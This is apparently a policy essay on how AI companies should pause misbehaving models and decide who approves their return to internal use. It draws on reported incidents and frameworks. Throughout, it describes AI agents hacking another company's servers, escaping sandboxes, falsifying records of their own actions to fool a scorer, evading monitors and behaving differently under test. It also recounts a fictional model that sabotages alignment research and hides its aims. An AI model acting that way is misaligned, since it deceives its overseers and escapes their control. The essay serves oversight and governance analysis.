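OpenAI's largest restart has the same gap. The company had paused reinforcement learning (the training stage in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety, and that the company said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically.

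OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the run restarted on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but does not identify who decided that they had been met. OpenAI may well have assigned someone to make that decision, but without a name or a role, outsiders can't tell whether that person is independent of the team that wanted the run to go ahead.

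OpenAI has been clearer about how it restarts work. It approves each project separately, and moves safety and alignment research into the new environments first. Before models affected by the incident return to a kind of work, it limits their environment, network access and prompts, and requires monitoring and review. This is much better than the restart on 7 July because someone has to think about each use.

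Most of these conditions still concern the model's surroundings. The largest training run is a partial exception, because OpenAI wanted more evidence from smaller runs that its models behaved as intended before going ahead. OpenAI also paused access to a separate long-running model after unexpected failures in internal use. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company restored only limited access after further tests and training.

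### Anthropic's pauses the same summer

Anthropic also paused some work that summer, after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which an outside tester's environment mistakenly had internet access. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported another, in a test where it had deliberately given the model internet access.

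According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks, it also paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

During the pause in evaluations, Anthropic built a monitor that detects attempts to probe or escape a test environment. The monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk tests into stronger sandboxes and searched recent records for earlier escapes. By 31 August the evaluations and most of the training were running again. Some high-risk training environments were still paused, awaiting either manual review or an updated monitor.

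Anthropic paused certain kinds of work, whereas OpenAI also took a particular model out of use. Anthropic does not report any pause in its staff's everyday use of the models involved.

Anthropic also resumed the evaluations before it had finished investigating why the models behaved as they did, which resembles OpenAI's mistake in July. The risk was lower, however, because Anthropic's new monitor looks for escape attempts, whichever flaw the model uses, while OpenAI's early repair closed only the routes the company knew about. The monitor gives some protection even if the model's disposition has not changed. Like OpenAI, Anthropic does not name anyone who approved the restart.

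Anthropic had used a stricter procedure in April, when it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month because new ones were arriving faster than staff could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities for reward hacking. Each repaired environment needed a new certification before it could enter another training run. A company could apply the same procedure to a model under investigation, requiring a separate certification for each kind of work before the model resumes it.

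### The cost of false alarms

Stopping a model quickly requires constant monitoring, which takes a lot of computing. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors, though the figure varies widely between projects. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the extra computing falls on internal research and that OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total computing it monitors, so the overall increase is unknown. If the monitored work were a tenth of the total, the overall increase would be about 2%.

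Monitoring also interrupts legitimate work. OpenAI warns customers that similar checks may pause or stop harmless tasks, including long-running ones and some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

People who get many trivial alarms tend to start dismissing them. If one in 100 of the roughly 21,000 actions that Anthropic blocked in August had paged a team, there would have been about seven pages a day, nearly all of them trivial. Anthropic has already had a similar problem with its training environments. Human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed automated warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use too long. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissal.

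The 30-minute rule could encourage the same mistake, because declaring an alert false is the only way to avoid a pause. Responders should have to record why they declared an alert false, and someone outside the project should check a sample of those records.

A difficult restart can also discourage people from stopping the model. An engineer who expects a stop to set colleagues back three weeks will be tempted to wait for more evidence. The company can reduce this temptation by letting responders restart the run themselves, and note why, if they can show that the alert was wrong. If the alert was correct, the model should stay stopped until the approver decides, even if staff have already fixed the flaw it used.

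## Whether internal use needs the same approval as external release

Once staff have stopped a model that showed a dangerous disposition, someone has to approve its return to work. Companies' existing process for approving public releases looks suitable. The developer tests the model, adds safeguards and has senior people agree that the remaining risk is acceptable. The simplest proposal is to require the same process before staff may use the model again, even if it will never be released to customers.

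The argument for requiring the same approval has three premises. A misbehaving model can cause serious harm even if no customer uses it. Internal use gives the model more access than customers would, often with fewer safeguards. And people outside the company can't see what is happening inside it. If all three are true, approval for internal use should be at least as demanding as approval for external release.

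### Harm without customers

Companies usually test products such as cars and toys before selling them because the buyer is most at risk. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay from January 2025, argues that this approach is inadequate for powerful AI, because a company can endanger the public just by possessing a model or using it internally. Thieves could steal the model, employees could misuse it, and AI agents could pursue goals nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying their own weights out of the company. Testing just before release can't prevent harm during the months of internal use before it.

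Some of these dangers don't depend on the decision about continued use. METR acknowledges that a thief can steal the weights of a model the company has stopped running. Maheshwari and colleagues add that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a released one, and may be harder. Employees could misuse even a well-behaved model. Discovering a dangerous disposition mainly changes the estimate of what agents might do on their own.

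Stix and colleagues concentrate on two scenarios. In one, a company unknowingly uses a scheming model to automate its AI research, and the model gains access and resources without anyone noticing. In the other, internal AI progress gives a company so much unseen power that it can disrupt democratic government. The second scenario could happen even with a perfectly obedient model, so it is mainly a reason to worry about who approves internal use and has little bearing on how strict the approval of a misbehaving model should be.

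These were predictions when METR and Stix and colleagues made them, but the Hugging Face break-in is a real example. Linch points out in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace* that most safety work by governments and companies aims to prevent misuse by outside users, whereas this incident involved no obviously malicious user. OpenAI's customers played no part either, yet the agents got into another company's production servers. This is enough to show that a model used only internally can hack outsiders, though the larger harms in the two scenarios are still predictions.

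### Access and safeguards

Customers usually reach a model through a metered and logged interface that gives it limited permissions. Kwon and Casper describe much broader internal use, in which employees may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions, connect it to other AI systems, or let it change experimental code and launch training runs. Companies also keep "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, for use in research.

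The evidence on safeguards is less clear. Stix and colleagues called their account speculative because outsiders knew so little, and they reasoned mainly from incentives. Safeguards often make a model less capable, and a company has less reason to invest in them when its only users are its own staff.

More recent evidence is mixed. Before the July incident, OpenAI was monitoring the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, and Anthropic screens every action on its main internal platform. But a company's monitoring may not work well. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, a METR staff member, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

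Counting safeguards can also be misleading, because many safeguards on public products are meant to prevent misuse. For a model with a dangerous disposition, the important safeguards are those that steer or check the model's own conduct.

### The 100-fold figure

OpenAI has measured how much difference this second kind of safeguard can make. After the Hugging Face incident, it built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task while attempting the ExploitGym hacking exercises. It ran the test with a light, generic system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any request), similar to those it uses when evaluating research models. It also ran the test with the system prompt and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work) from the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI found that the model's propensity to compromise infrastructure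 could fall more than 100-fold with the ChatGPT set-up.

The company's technical report gives the same figure for ChatGPT in one passage, but in another attributes a similar drop to the setup of Codex, its coding tool. Codex's system prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, which would help explain the improvement.

This result is a good reason to approve a model together with its set-up. A developer that tests a model with its production prompt learns little about how it will behave on a research cluster with a lighter prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public, made up about 5% of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Greenblatt, and was running without the filters that normally block cyberattacks. A model that is fit for release in one set-up can therefore be unfit for internal use in another.

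The figure is weaker evidence that internal use generally has fewer safeguards. OpenAI deliberately removes some protections from hacking exercises to measure what its models can do, and staff who use Codex for everyday coding may have much the same set-up as customers. The technical report describes the experiments as preliminary, and they cover only one kind of task. OpenAI writes that the propensity "can drop" this far, which does not establish the size of the usual drop.

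Even a drop this large might not make the model safe. OpenAI gives the ratio but not the underlying rates. If the model attacked infrastructure in, say, 10% of runs with the light prompt, a 100-fold drop would leave 0.1%, or 20 runs in every 20,000. In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and Greenblatt found that just one of them had set up the main message board.

A better prompt also leaves the model unchanged, so the behaviour may return if the model stops following the prompt. OpenAI has found that its models remember instructions less well during long runs. Other agents can also persuade a model to misbehave. In July, one agent recognised that it should not attack Hugging Face, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board.

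The finding is still useful to an approver because changing a prompt and harness is much easier than retraining a model. A company could require its staff to use the production set-up by default and to get separate permission for tests that need the safeguards off.

### What outsiders can see

After a release, customers report problems, independent researchers study the model, and journalists and competitors look for faults. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use produces no such signals, so outsiders learn only what the company decides to disclose. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where US government inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, for which companies must submit detailed protocols before testing begins.

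The public learned of the Hugging Face incident because the agents had left OpenAI's systems and their victim announced a break-in. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the company could have chosen whether to tell anyone. Linch suspects there may be other major incidents that outsiders haven't heard about. Visibility has improved a little since then, but companies still control most of what outsiders see.

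Poor visibility into internal use matters because an approver will sometimes be wrong. If a company releases a model it should have held back, customers will probably complain and the company can correct its mistake. A mistake about internal use may last much longer. An approver could allow for this by requiring more evidence before approving internal use. The company could also have outsiders inspect the records afterwards, which would replace some of the missing scrutiny without slowing the approval.

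### How far the argument goes

The premises are mostly true for a model with a dangerous disposition, and they are a good reason to make internal approval as strict as release approval. But they don't show that the same people should apply the same tests. An approver considering a release has to think hard about what strangers might do with the model, while an approver considering internal use should think more about what the model might do with the company's own systems.

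Kwon and Casper come closest to arguing for identical treatment. They want internal use of comparable systems to trigger "the same security and safety requirements" that developers already apply to external products. But they are writing about regulation, and they worry that companies could avoid those requirements by keeping a model in-house. METR wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, improve internal monitoring and security, and disclose more, but it doesn't propose an approval like the one for external release.

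### The case against equal approval

Releasing a model gives far more people access to it. Some will be criminals, and a company can't vet users as it vets employees. Even METR accepts that testing before release can prevent many harms, including cybercrime and the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. Stricter approval for release is therefore reasonable where the danger is misuse. The number of users matters much less when the danger comes from the model's own conduct, because a handful of researchers can launch thousands of agents and give them access to the company's systems.

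Release is also harder to reverse if the company publishes the weights, since anyone can keep a copy. If customers use the model over the internet, the company can switch it off. METR points out that this would stop further misuse by outsiders, just as ending internal use would stop the risks from that use. Neither step undoes what the model has already done, and faults in its past internal work can be hard to find.

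Another objection is that companies need internal use to discover failures that tests miss. OpenAI found new kinds of failure in its long-running model this way, and could pause the model because access was limited and monitored. If the company had required strict approval before any internal use, it might have found these failures later, perhaps after customers did.

This is a good reason to keep the first approval fairly light, while nobody knows of a problem. Once staff have found a dangerous disposition, the company has already learned the most important thing it could learn from internal use, so it needs another reason to continue. The benefit also depends on someone monitoring the model, and OpenAI's reasoning monitors were not running on the July evaluations.

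Safety researchers may need the model more than anyone, because they have to run it to find out why it misbehaved and whether a repair has worked. The July investigation shows how cutting off access to a model can hinder this work. According to Greenblatt, the METR and Redwood Research investigators could not query the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had done, so they could not try the same situation with one detail changed.

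Requiring release-style approval to study the model itself would make the research very hard to begin, and would add little protection if the model were properly isolated. But "safety research" can also mean using the model to study other models, in which case the company relies on the model's output. Charnock and colleagues count alignment and safety research among the "privileged tasks" that shape a developer's research, development or infrastructure. A model that falsifies tests should not get easy approval to test other models merely because the work concerns safety.

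The most practical objection to approving every version is that it would be slow. Staff might wait weeks for a full review before they could try a change that took an afternoon to make. Kwon and Casper describe how internal models can change continuously as staff train them on new data, connect them to new tools and create variants for different jobs. They also warn that badly designed rules could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments.

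A company doesn't have to approve each version separately, though. Under the reporting scheme that Maheshwari and colleagues propose, staff could fix a bug or add a single tool without writing a new safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. If several similar models were in use, the company could report on the riskiest and explain why that model's safety case also covers the others. It would need to update the safety case after a serious, unforeseen incident, or if the model became more capable of causing harm, more inclined to cause it or better placed to do so.

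An approver could use these triggers to decide when a model needs a new approval. Small changes can still add up to a large one, so Maheshwari and colleagues also want a report every three months. Their scheme gives companies 14 days to update an invalidated safety case. That may be a reasonable amount of time to write the update, but a model with a dangerous disposition should stay paused or restricted while staff write it.

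### A comparison with biosafety

Biology laboratories already need approval for some work that will never lead to a product. METR cites research on dangerous pathogens as work that requires strong security long before anyone uses the results. Stix and colleagues chose biological agents as one of their main comparisons with AI because the harm could spread quickly, widely and irreversibly.

In the United States, institutions that receive National Institutes of Health money for recombinant DNA research have long needed an institutional biosafety committee that includes people with no other connection to the institution. The committee must approve certain experiments before they begin. Researchers can start some lower-risk experiments as soon as they notify the committee, and others are exempt. A scientist can't avoid review by promising to keep an engineered organism inside the building, because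 part of the committee's job is to consider what would happen if it got out.

In biological research, the level of review depends on the experiment as well as the organism. For example, researchers may need prior approval to grow a bacterium in large volumes, even if the rules for working with a small flask of it are much lighter. An AI company could similarly require more approval for some uses of a model than for others.

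Reviewing an AI model also differs from biosafety review in other ways. A biosafety committee normally reviews a defined experiment in a known laboratory, with containment standards based on decades of experience, whereas an AI model's tools and tasks may change from one day to the next. Unlike bacteria, a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. A developer may also have a model write code for the system that monitors it.

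Delay can also be more disruptive at an AI company, because holding up its best model may affect most of its engineers, whereas a biosafety committee that holds up one experiment mainly affects one research group. The company would therefore need a faster procedure than a biosafety committee's and would have to revisit its approvals more often. It could still include outsiders, as biosafety committees do.

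### Three forms of approval

One option is for the people who approve external releases to apply the same tests to internal use. This is simple to explain, and it prevents a company from avoiding its own rules by keeping a model in-house.

The company could instead require approval for internal use from a person or body as senior as whoever approves releases, possibly the same one. The approver would consider what the model could do with the access that staff plan to give it, which is a different question from the one considered for a release.

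A third possibility is to grade approval by use, so that a fairly junior manager could approve low-risk work while the most sensitive work would need approval from the organisation's most senior leaders. Kwon and Casper suggest criteria of this kind for deciding when regulation should apply: whether the organisation relies on a system's work, whether the system has access to sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. The privileged tasks that Charnock and colleagues list would be a good starting point for the highest grade. They include safety research, AI research and engineering, generating training data, evaluating models and maintaining core infrastructure.

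The table gives the likely result of each approach in four cases.

| Case | Identical approval | Equal rank, different question | Graded by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest model that is easily misused | Refusal, because the model is unfit for release | Permission, with controls on staff | Permission for most work, with tighter limits on the dangerous ability |
| A model that tampers with tests, wanted for coding | Possible permission, if customers could tolerate the fault | Permission only for code that staff can check independently | Quick permission for minor code, senior review for sensitive code |
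| The same model, studied in isolation | Refusal or a long delay | Permission after a senior review | Quick permission if the isolation is strong |
| The same model, wanted for training its successor | No clear answer, because no customer will use this model | Refusal in most circumstances | Highest grade, and refusal in most circumstances |

Claude Mythos Preview resembles the honest model in one respect. Maheshwari and colleagues report that Anthropic does not plan to make it generally available, because it can find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own and would help attackers. Mythos Preview had also misbehaved. If a model had the same skills but a clean record, requiring the same approval for internal use as for release would force Anthropic to keep it from its own engineers mainly because of what criminals might do with it. Employees could misuse it too, but the company can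 vet them, log their work and let only a few use the hacking abilities. In this case, it makes sense for release to be harder to approve than internal use.

Suppose a model sometimes edits a failing test so that its code appears to pass. Internal use of this model may be harder to approve than external release. The company might release it with a warning, since customers can check the code or choose another product. But if staff use it internally, it could corrupt the tests they rely on to judge whether the next model is safe.

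The July agents took test tampering much further. Greenblatt reports that at least 20% of the agents studied showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, and in some of these an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. All the successful examples the investigators found were small trials, and the falsifications were aimed at an automated scorer, not people. That offers little reassurance to a company that uses automated reviewers to check its code.

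An approver concerned with the company's own systems would probably keep a model that has shown a dangerous disposition away from test code, but let it write code that staff can check with tests it can't change. Grading uses by risk would spare senior staff from reviewing every small job. "Coding" is too broad for a single grade, though, because it includes both the canteen's menu page and the software that trains the next model.

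Requiring the same approval for internal use as for external release works worst when researchers want to study the model in isolation, because the disposition that prevents its release is also the reason to study it. Under a graded system, a less senior approver could permit the study quickly if security staff outside the research team had confirmed that the sandbox was secure. That would be hard to confirm for a model like OpenAI's, which had already escaped from a sandbox. A senior approver should decide on any study of such a model, even if the researchers only want to ask it a few questions.

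Using the model to train its successor should require the strictest approval. The older model might generate training data, build practice tasks, grade answers or write training code. Maheshwari and colleagues warn that sabotage of this work could compound over time and be difficult to detect. Even without intending sabotage, an older model that tends to game tests could do damage by giving high marks to a successor that does the same.

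No customer would use the older model, but its successor could inherit the fault and expose everyone who uses the released product to it. This is a reason for stricter approval of internal use, although the wide reach of a public release is usually an argument for lighter approval. The company's review of the successor before release might miss the fault, especially if the older model had helped write the tests. Using an earlier model without the disposition would be safer in most cases, even if the work took longer.

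Grading by use gives the most sensible results across the four cases, if the highest-grade uses go to someone as senior as the release approver who considers the specific risks of internal use. Its main weakness is that whoever chooses the grade can largely determine the outcome. Kwon and Casper point out that rules based on what a system does depend on companies' own reports, which regulators can't easily verify. Within a company, a team in a hurry could similarly describe work on the training software as routine coding. The company should therefore treat every use of a model with a known dangerous disposition as highest-grade until the approver assigns a lower grade, and the team that wants to use the model should have no say in that decision.

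## Choosing who approves

A company can carefully grade the uses of a misbehaving model without settling who makes the final decision on them. Its safety framework is the natural place to specify this. The largest developers' frameworks identify who decides on releases, and several now also cover some internal use. They are much vaguer about who decides when a model already in use has just done something alarming.

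### Anthropic's rule

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives the final decision to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Company experts assess the risks and draft a risk report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The CEO and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and settle "any downstream deployment or development plans". Afterwards they share the decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

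The board and the trust must both approve the report themselves if Anthropic relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already create. There is nearly always a less careful rival, so a company could use this argument to justify almost anything, and it makes sense to require the agreement of people who don't run the company. OpenAI's framework also allows the company to weaken its safeguards if a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI would have to admit the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival, but the framework doesn't require the board's consent.

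Since April, the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). These powers help the trust judge the company's reasoning but don't let it stop the company from using a model.

The policy covers an internal model if its risks from misalignment or automated research go well beyond those Anthropic has already analysed. It always covers models that do large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic also considers a model's "propensities", so a dangerous disposition can affect the decision even if the model's abilities have not changed.

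Timing is a problem because the approval is part of a report that Anthropic writes every three to six months, with extra analyses for unusually risky models. If staff find three weeks after a report that a model has been hiding its edits, the policy doesn't require anyone to ask the officer at that point, even though the officer's duty to approve "relevant model development or deployment decisions" could well cover continued use. The policy also doesn't specify what happens if the CEO and the officer disagree.

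### OpenAI's rule

Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's tests and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes all final decisions. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

OpenAI's advisory group has no veto, and the framework states that it cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can decide without the group, so the group's silence should not be taken as permission.

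OpenAI's framework applies to agents that staff use only internally if they substantially extend what the company's models can do. It also applies when OpenAI changes how it uses an existing model so much that the old safety analysis no longer fits. But the framework's thresholds measure capability, and a model's propensity to undermine its safeguards or deliberately underperform in tests comes under "research categories" that OpenAI is still studying. Once a model reaches a High or Critical capability threshold, its safeguards must also hold up against any such propensity that staff discover.

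The framework also covers only harms that would kill or badly injure thousands of people or cost the economy about $100 billion or more. Breaking into another company's servers to find test answers does far less harm than that. The same habit in a more capable model might cause harm on that scale, but someone has to make that argument before the framework's procedures begin.

The "fast-track" clause is the most useful part for a sudden finding. If a risk of severe harm develops quickly, for example because OpenAI's understanding of a model's safety has changed, the company can ask the advisory group to process a report urgently. The chair also coordinates any immediate response with leadership. The clause would have suited the discovery of the agents' message board in June, if staff had recognised how serious it was.

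OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would extend the framework. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, keeps the same bodies. As 日本時事新聞 reports, a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research into internal use, and another before release. The advisory group "may" check these decisions, and the board committee oversees them. The group has the final say on one matter, whether to publish an incident when staff disagree about it. OpenAI could give the group similar authority over whether a misbehaving model returns to use, but the published rules don't.

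### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind extended its *Frontier Safety Framework* to some internal use in September 2025. If a model could greatly accelerate AI research, the laboratory wants a safety case before large-scale internal use as well as before release. A corporate governance body decides whether the case is adequate. The framework's February 2025 version gave several internal councils as examples, including one for the safety of artificial general intelligence.

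The framework also covers models that might undermine human control, but it classifies them by ability. A model reaches the relevant level when it can reason about its situation and act stealthily enough that the laboratory can't rule out the danger, even if the model has never tried anything.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, addresses internal use mostly by limiting access. Meta would not release a model in its "high" risk category and would allow only a core research team to use it. For a "critical" model, it would stop development and limit access to a few experts. A leadership team decides on release after reviewing the risk assessment. The categories depend on whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or a chemical or biological attack, so a model that lies to its own engineers could remain in the lowest category.

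xAI, which develops the Grok models, has set a threshold for a disposition. Its August 2025 *Risk Management Framework* requires a model to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models state things they don't believe when under pressure. That is a very generous limit, and it applies to deploying the system, with no separate rule for the company's own research. Still, it shows that a company can write a behavioural threshold into its policy.

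### What the rules leave out

The table covers the four frameworks with provisions on internal use. The fourth column lists only powers that the frameworks themselves provide, because a board can normally overrule its executives anyway.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule | Internal use | What triggers the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Company experts and internal critics, usually with outside feedback | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | No general power, but the board and trust must approve cases that rest heavily on rivals' risks | Models much riskier than those already analysed | Capability or disposition, through a periodic report |
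| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | CEO or the CEO's designee | Board | Major new agents and significant changes of use | Capability, with disposition considered afterwards |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case | A corporate governance body | Nobody named | Large-scale use of models that could greatly speed up AI research | Capability |
| Meta | Internal and outside experts | A leadership team | Nobody named | Limits on who has access to dangerous models | Capability |

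None of these frameworks specifies who approves returning a misbehaving model to internal use. Anthropic's comes closest, because it gives the officer broad duties and takes a model's dispositions into account. At OpenAI, the CEO would presumably decide, if the framework's procedures covered the question at all.

The omission probably comes from how companies designed these rules. The procedure starts when somebody proposes a change, such as releasing a model or using it more widely. When a model already in use misbehaves, its use continues without anyone having to propose anything.

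A company could fix much of this by adding one sentence to its framework saying that any use of a model after it is found to have a dangerous disposition counts as a new deployment. The person who already approves deployments would then have to decide whether to allow it. That person may not be the right choice, but the model could not return to use without a decision.

### What happened with Astra

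OpenAI's Astra model shows how a framework can govern internal work. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

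OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access. Work that met the requirements continued, and monitors had to check every use of Astra that involved tools. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that some of Astra's training and evaluations complied but a significant number of jobs were still paused.

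By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI, Astra had built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. The company also judged its safeguards good enough for release, and it released the model on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the first finding. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

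Whether OpenAI followed its own rule is debatable. Under its framework, the company must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune describes this as a commitment to pause once a model reaches the threshold. OpenAI paused only part of the work. In its defence, it had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical, and it introduced stricter controls at once. But in 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model got this far, and on 18 August it was still planning the update. It therefore had to decide what counted as adequate safeguards while part of the work on its most valuable model was paused.

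OpenAI's posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September attribute these decisions to "we". Under the framework, the CEO or a designee should have made them on the advisory group's recommendation. None of the posts confirms that this happened or reports what the group recommended.

Astra was also an unusual case because it behaved well in OpenAI's published tests. In a simulated hacking exercise that tempted models to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. These results are evidence against the interpretation in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which took a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a signal that Astra was showing signs of misalignment. OpenAI later cautioned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of failures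 in tests does not establish reliability elsewhere, partly because of evaluation awareness.

The framework led to strict controls on Astra, a capable model with a fairly clean record that had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI treated the case of the research model that did most of the damage mainly as a security incident. It published no decision under the framework for that model's restart on 7 July or its eventual shutdown.

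OpenAI has since moved closer to a rule based on disposition. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation that a model must pass before internal use. OpenAI then restricted Astra's use for a period before making it more widely available to staff as a coding agent. This is an improvement because a failed test now stops the model automatically. Someone must still be able to decide that a failure was a false alarm, and the overview does not identify that person. The tests may also become harder to interpret. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to.

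In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The documentation would give an approver something definite to accept or reject. OpenAI is still working on the framework that would make this requirement a rule.

### Would a company give up a model it needs?

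In all these arrangements, the people who decide also benefit from the model. Suppose a month without it would cost the company $50 million, while a month of continued use carries a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, so stopping is better. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the harm, its own expected loss is $10 million, and continuing looks cheaper. An executive could make this mistake without intending to put other people at risk.

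Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, made a pessimistic case in *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024). He imagines a company whose models already do almost all of its intellectual work. A model tries to hack its data centre to get unmonitored computing power, and staff notice only because it makes a silly mistake. The lead safety researcher wants to shut down all use of the models. Colleagues object that AI models do strange things all the time, that this one may have been imitating stories about rogue AI from its training data, and that competitors are close behind.

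Shlegeris doubts that the safety researcher would win the argument. One failed escape doesn't prove that the model has a lasting plan, so anyone who wants to keep using the model can find another reasonable-sounding explanation. The desire to find one grows with the amount of work the model does.

Events in 2026 were somewhat more encouraging. OpenAI shut down the research model behind the July attack and locked away its weights. It also responded to a much smaller incident on 20 September, when an agent in training exploited a misconfiguration in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and that staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated.

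OpenAI's 11-day halt is the best evidence that a company will not always find an excuse to carry on, because it was expensive and no one had forced OpenAI into it by announcing a break-in. The July shutdown is weaker evidence because few staff used that model, OpenAI never intended to release it, and the victim had already gone public.

Other decisions fit Shlegeris's argument better. Anthropic kept using Mythos Preview after a few dozen significant incidents, some involving concealment, and cited the model's great value as one reason. Axios reports that in August 2026 Anthropic concluded it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI announced a pause a few days later. The two companies had different models and evidence, so either or both could have been right, but each was judging its own case.

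None of these episodes involved permanently giving up a model that most of the company's engineers relied on. Companies have accepted pauses of about two weeks, and sometimes longer for particular projects. Whether they would retire their best model is still unknown, and that decision gets harder as models do more of the work.

The conflict of interest has limits. A chief executive has selfish reasons to be careful, because an internal model can attack the company's own systems first, as OpenAI's did. These reasons are weaker for gradual harm than for sudden, visible damage. If a model introduces flaws into its successor's training data, for example, the company benefits from using the model months before the problem appears.

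Safety staff have incentives too. If a head of safety approves a model that causes a disaster, everyone will know, but the research lost to an unnecessary refusal is hard to see. Someone who can only veto use may refuse too often. This is less of a worry after a dangerous finding than before one, but it is a reason to have the approver record what would be lost by stopping as well as the risk of continuing.

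### The vote on Agent-4

*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, imagines how a committee might handle the decision. OpenBrain, a leading American company, uses its newest model, Agent-4, internally to do AI research. An older model that monitors Agent-4 finds signs that it is sabotaging alignment research. For example, some copies do better at this research when staff add random noise to their internal workings, which suggests they may have been underperforming deliberately. Tests of Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover.

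In the scenario AI 2027, an oversight committee of company leaders and government officials decides whether to keep using Agent-4, an AI model that may be disloyal. The evidence is worrying but inconclusive, and a Chinese competitor is about two months behind. In one of the two endings, the committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4 with some quick fixes. The warning signs stop after further training, but only because Agent-4 has become better at hiding its aims. It then builds a successor loyal to Agent-4, and humanity eventually loses control. In the other ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 while researchers investigate. They find proof that it is disloyal, and the committee returns to older, safer models.

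AI 2027 is a fictional scenario that includes both outcomes of the committee's vote, so the vote isn't evidence of what a real committee would do, but the scenario is useful for testing a proposed procedure. Adding government officials makes the committee more independent of OpenBrain's profits, but the officials are just as afraid of losing to China, so they have much the same stake in using the model.

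The voting rule also matters. With ten members, six votes are enough to continue using the model under a simple majority. A two-thirds rule would require seven, so the same six-to-four split would keep Agent-4 out of use. A higher bar seems reasonable when four informed people believe a model is sabotaging safety research. It also gives those in favour a reason to gather better evidence, since six votes would no longer be enough.

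### Five possible approvers

Few companies would want a ten-person committee for every decision. Realistic approvers range from the head of the research project to an organisation outside the company.

| Possible approver | Knowledge | Speed | Independence | Stake in continued use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lead | Knows the project and the model's habits best | Hours | Very little | High, because the project is waiting |
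| Head of safety | Good on risks, less detailed on the work | Hours | Moderate, if the CEO can't easily dismiss them | Moderate, because safety research may need the model |
| CEO with a safety officer | Depends on briefings, but can see the whole company | About a day | Little for the CEO, more for the officer | High for the CEO |
| Board committee | Limited without good briefings | Days | Better, though directors may rely on the executives | Moderate, through duties to the company |
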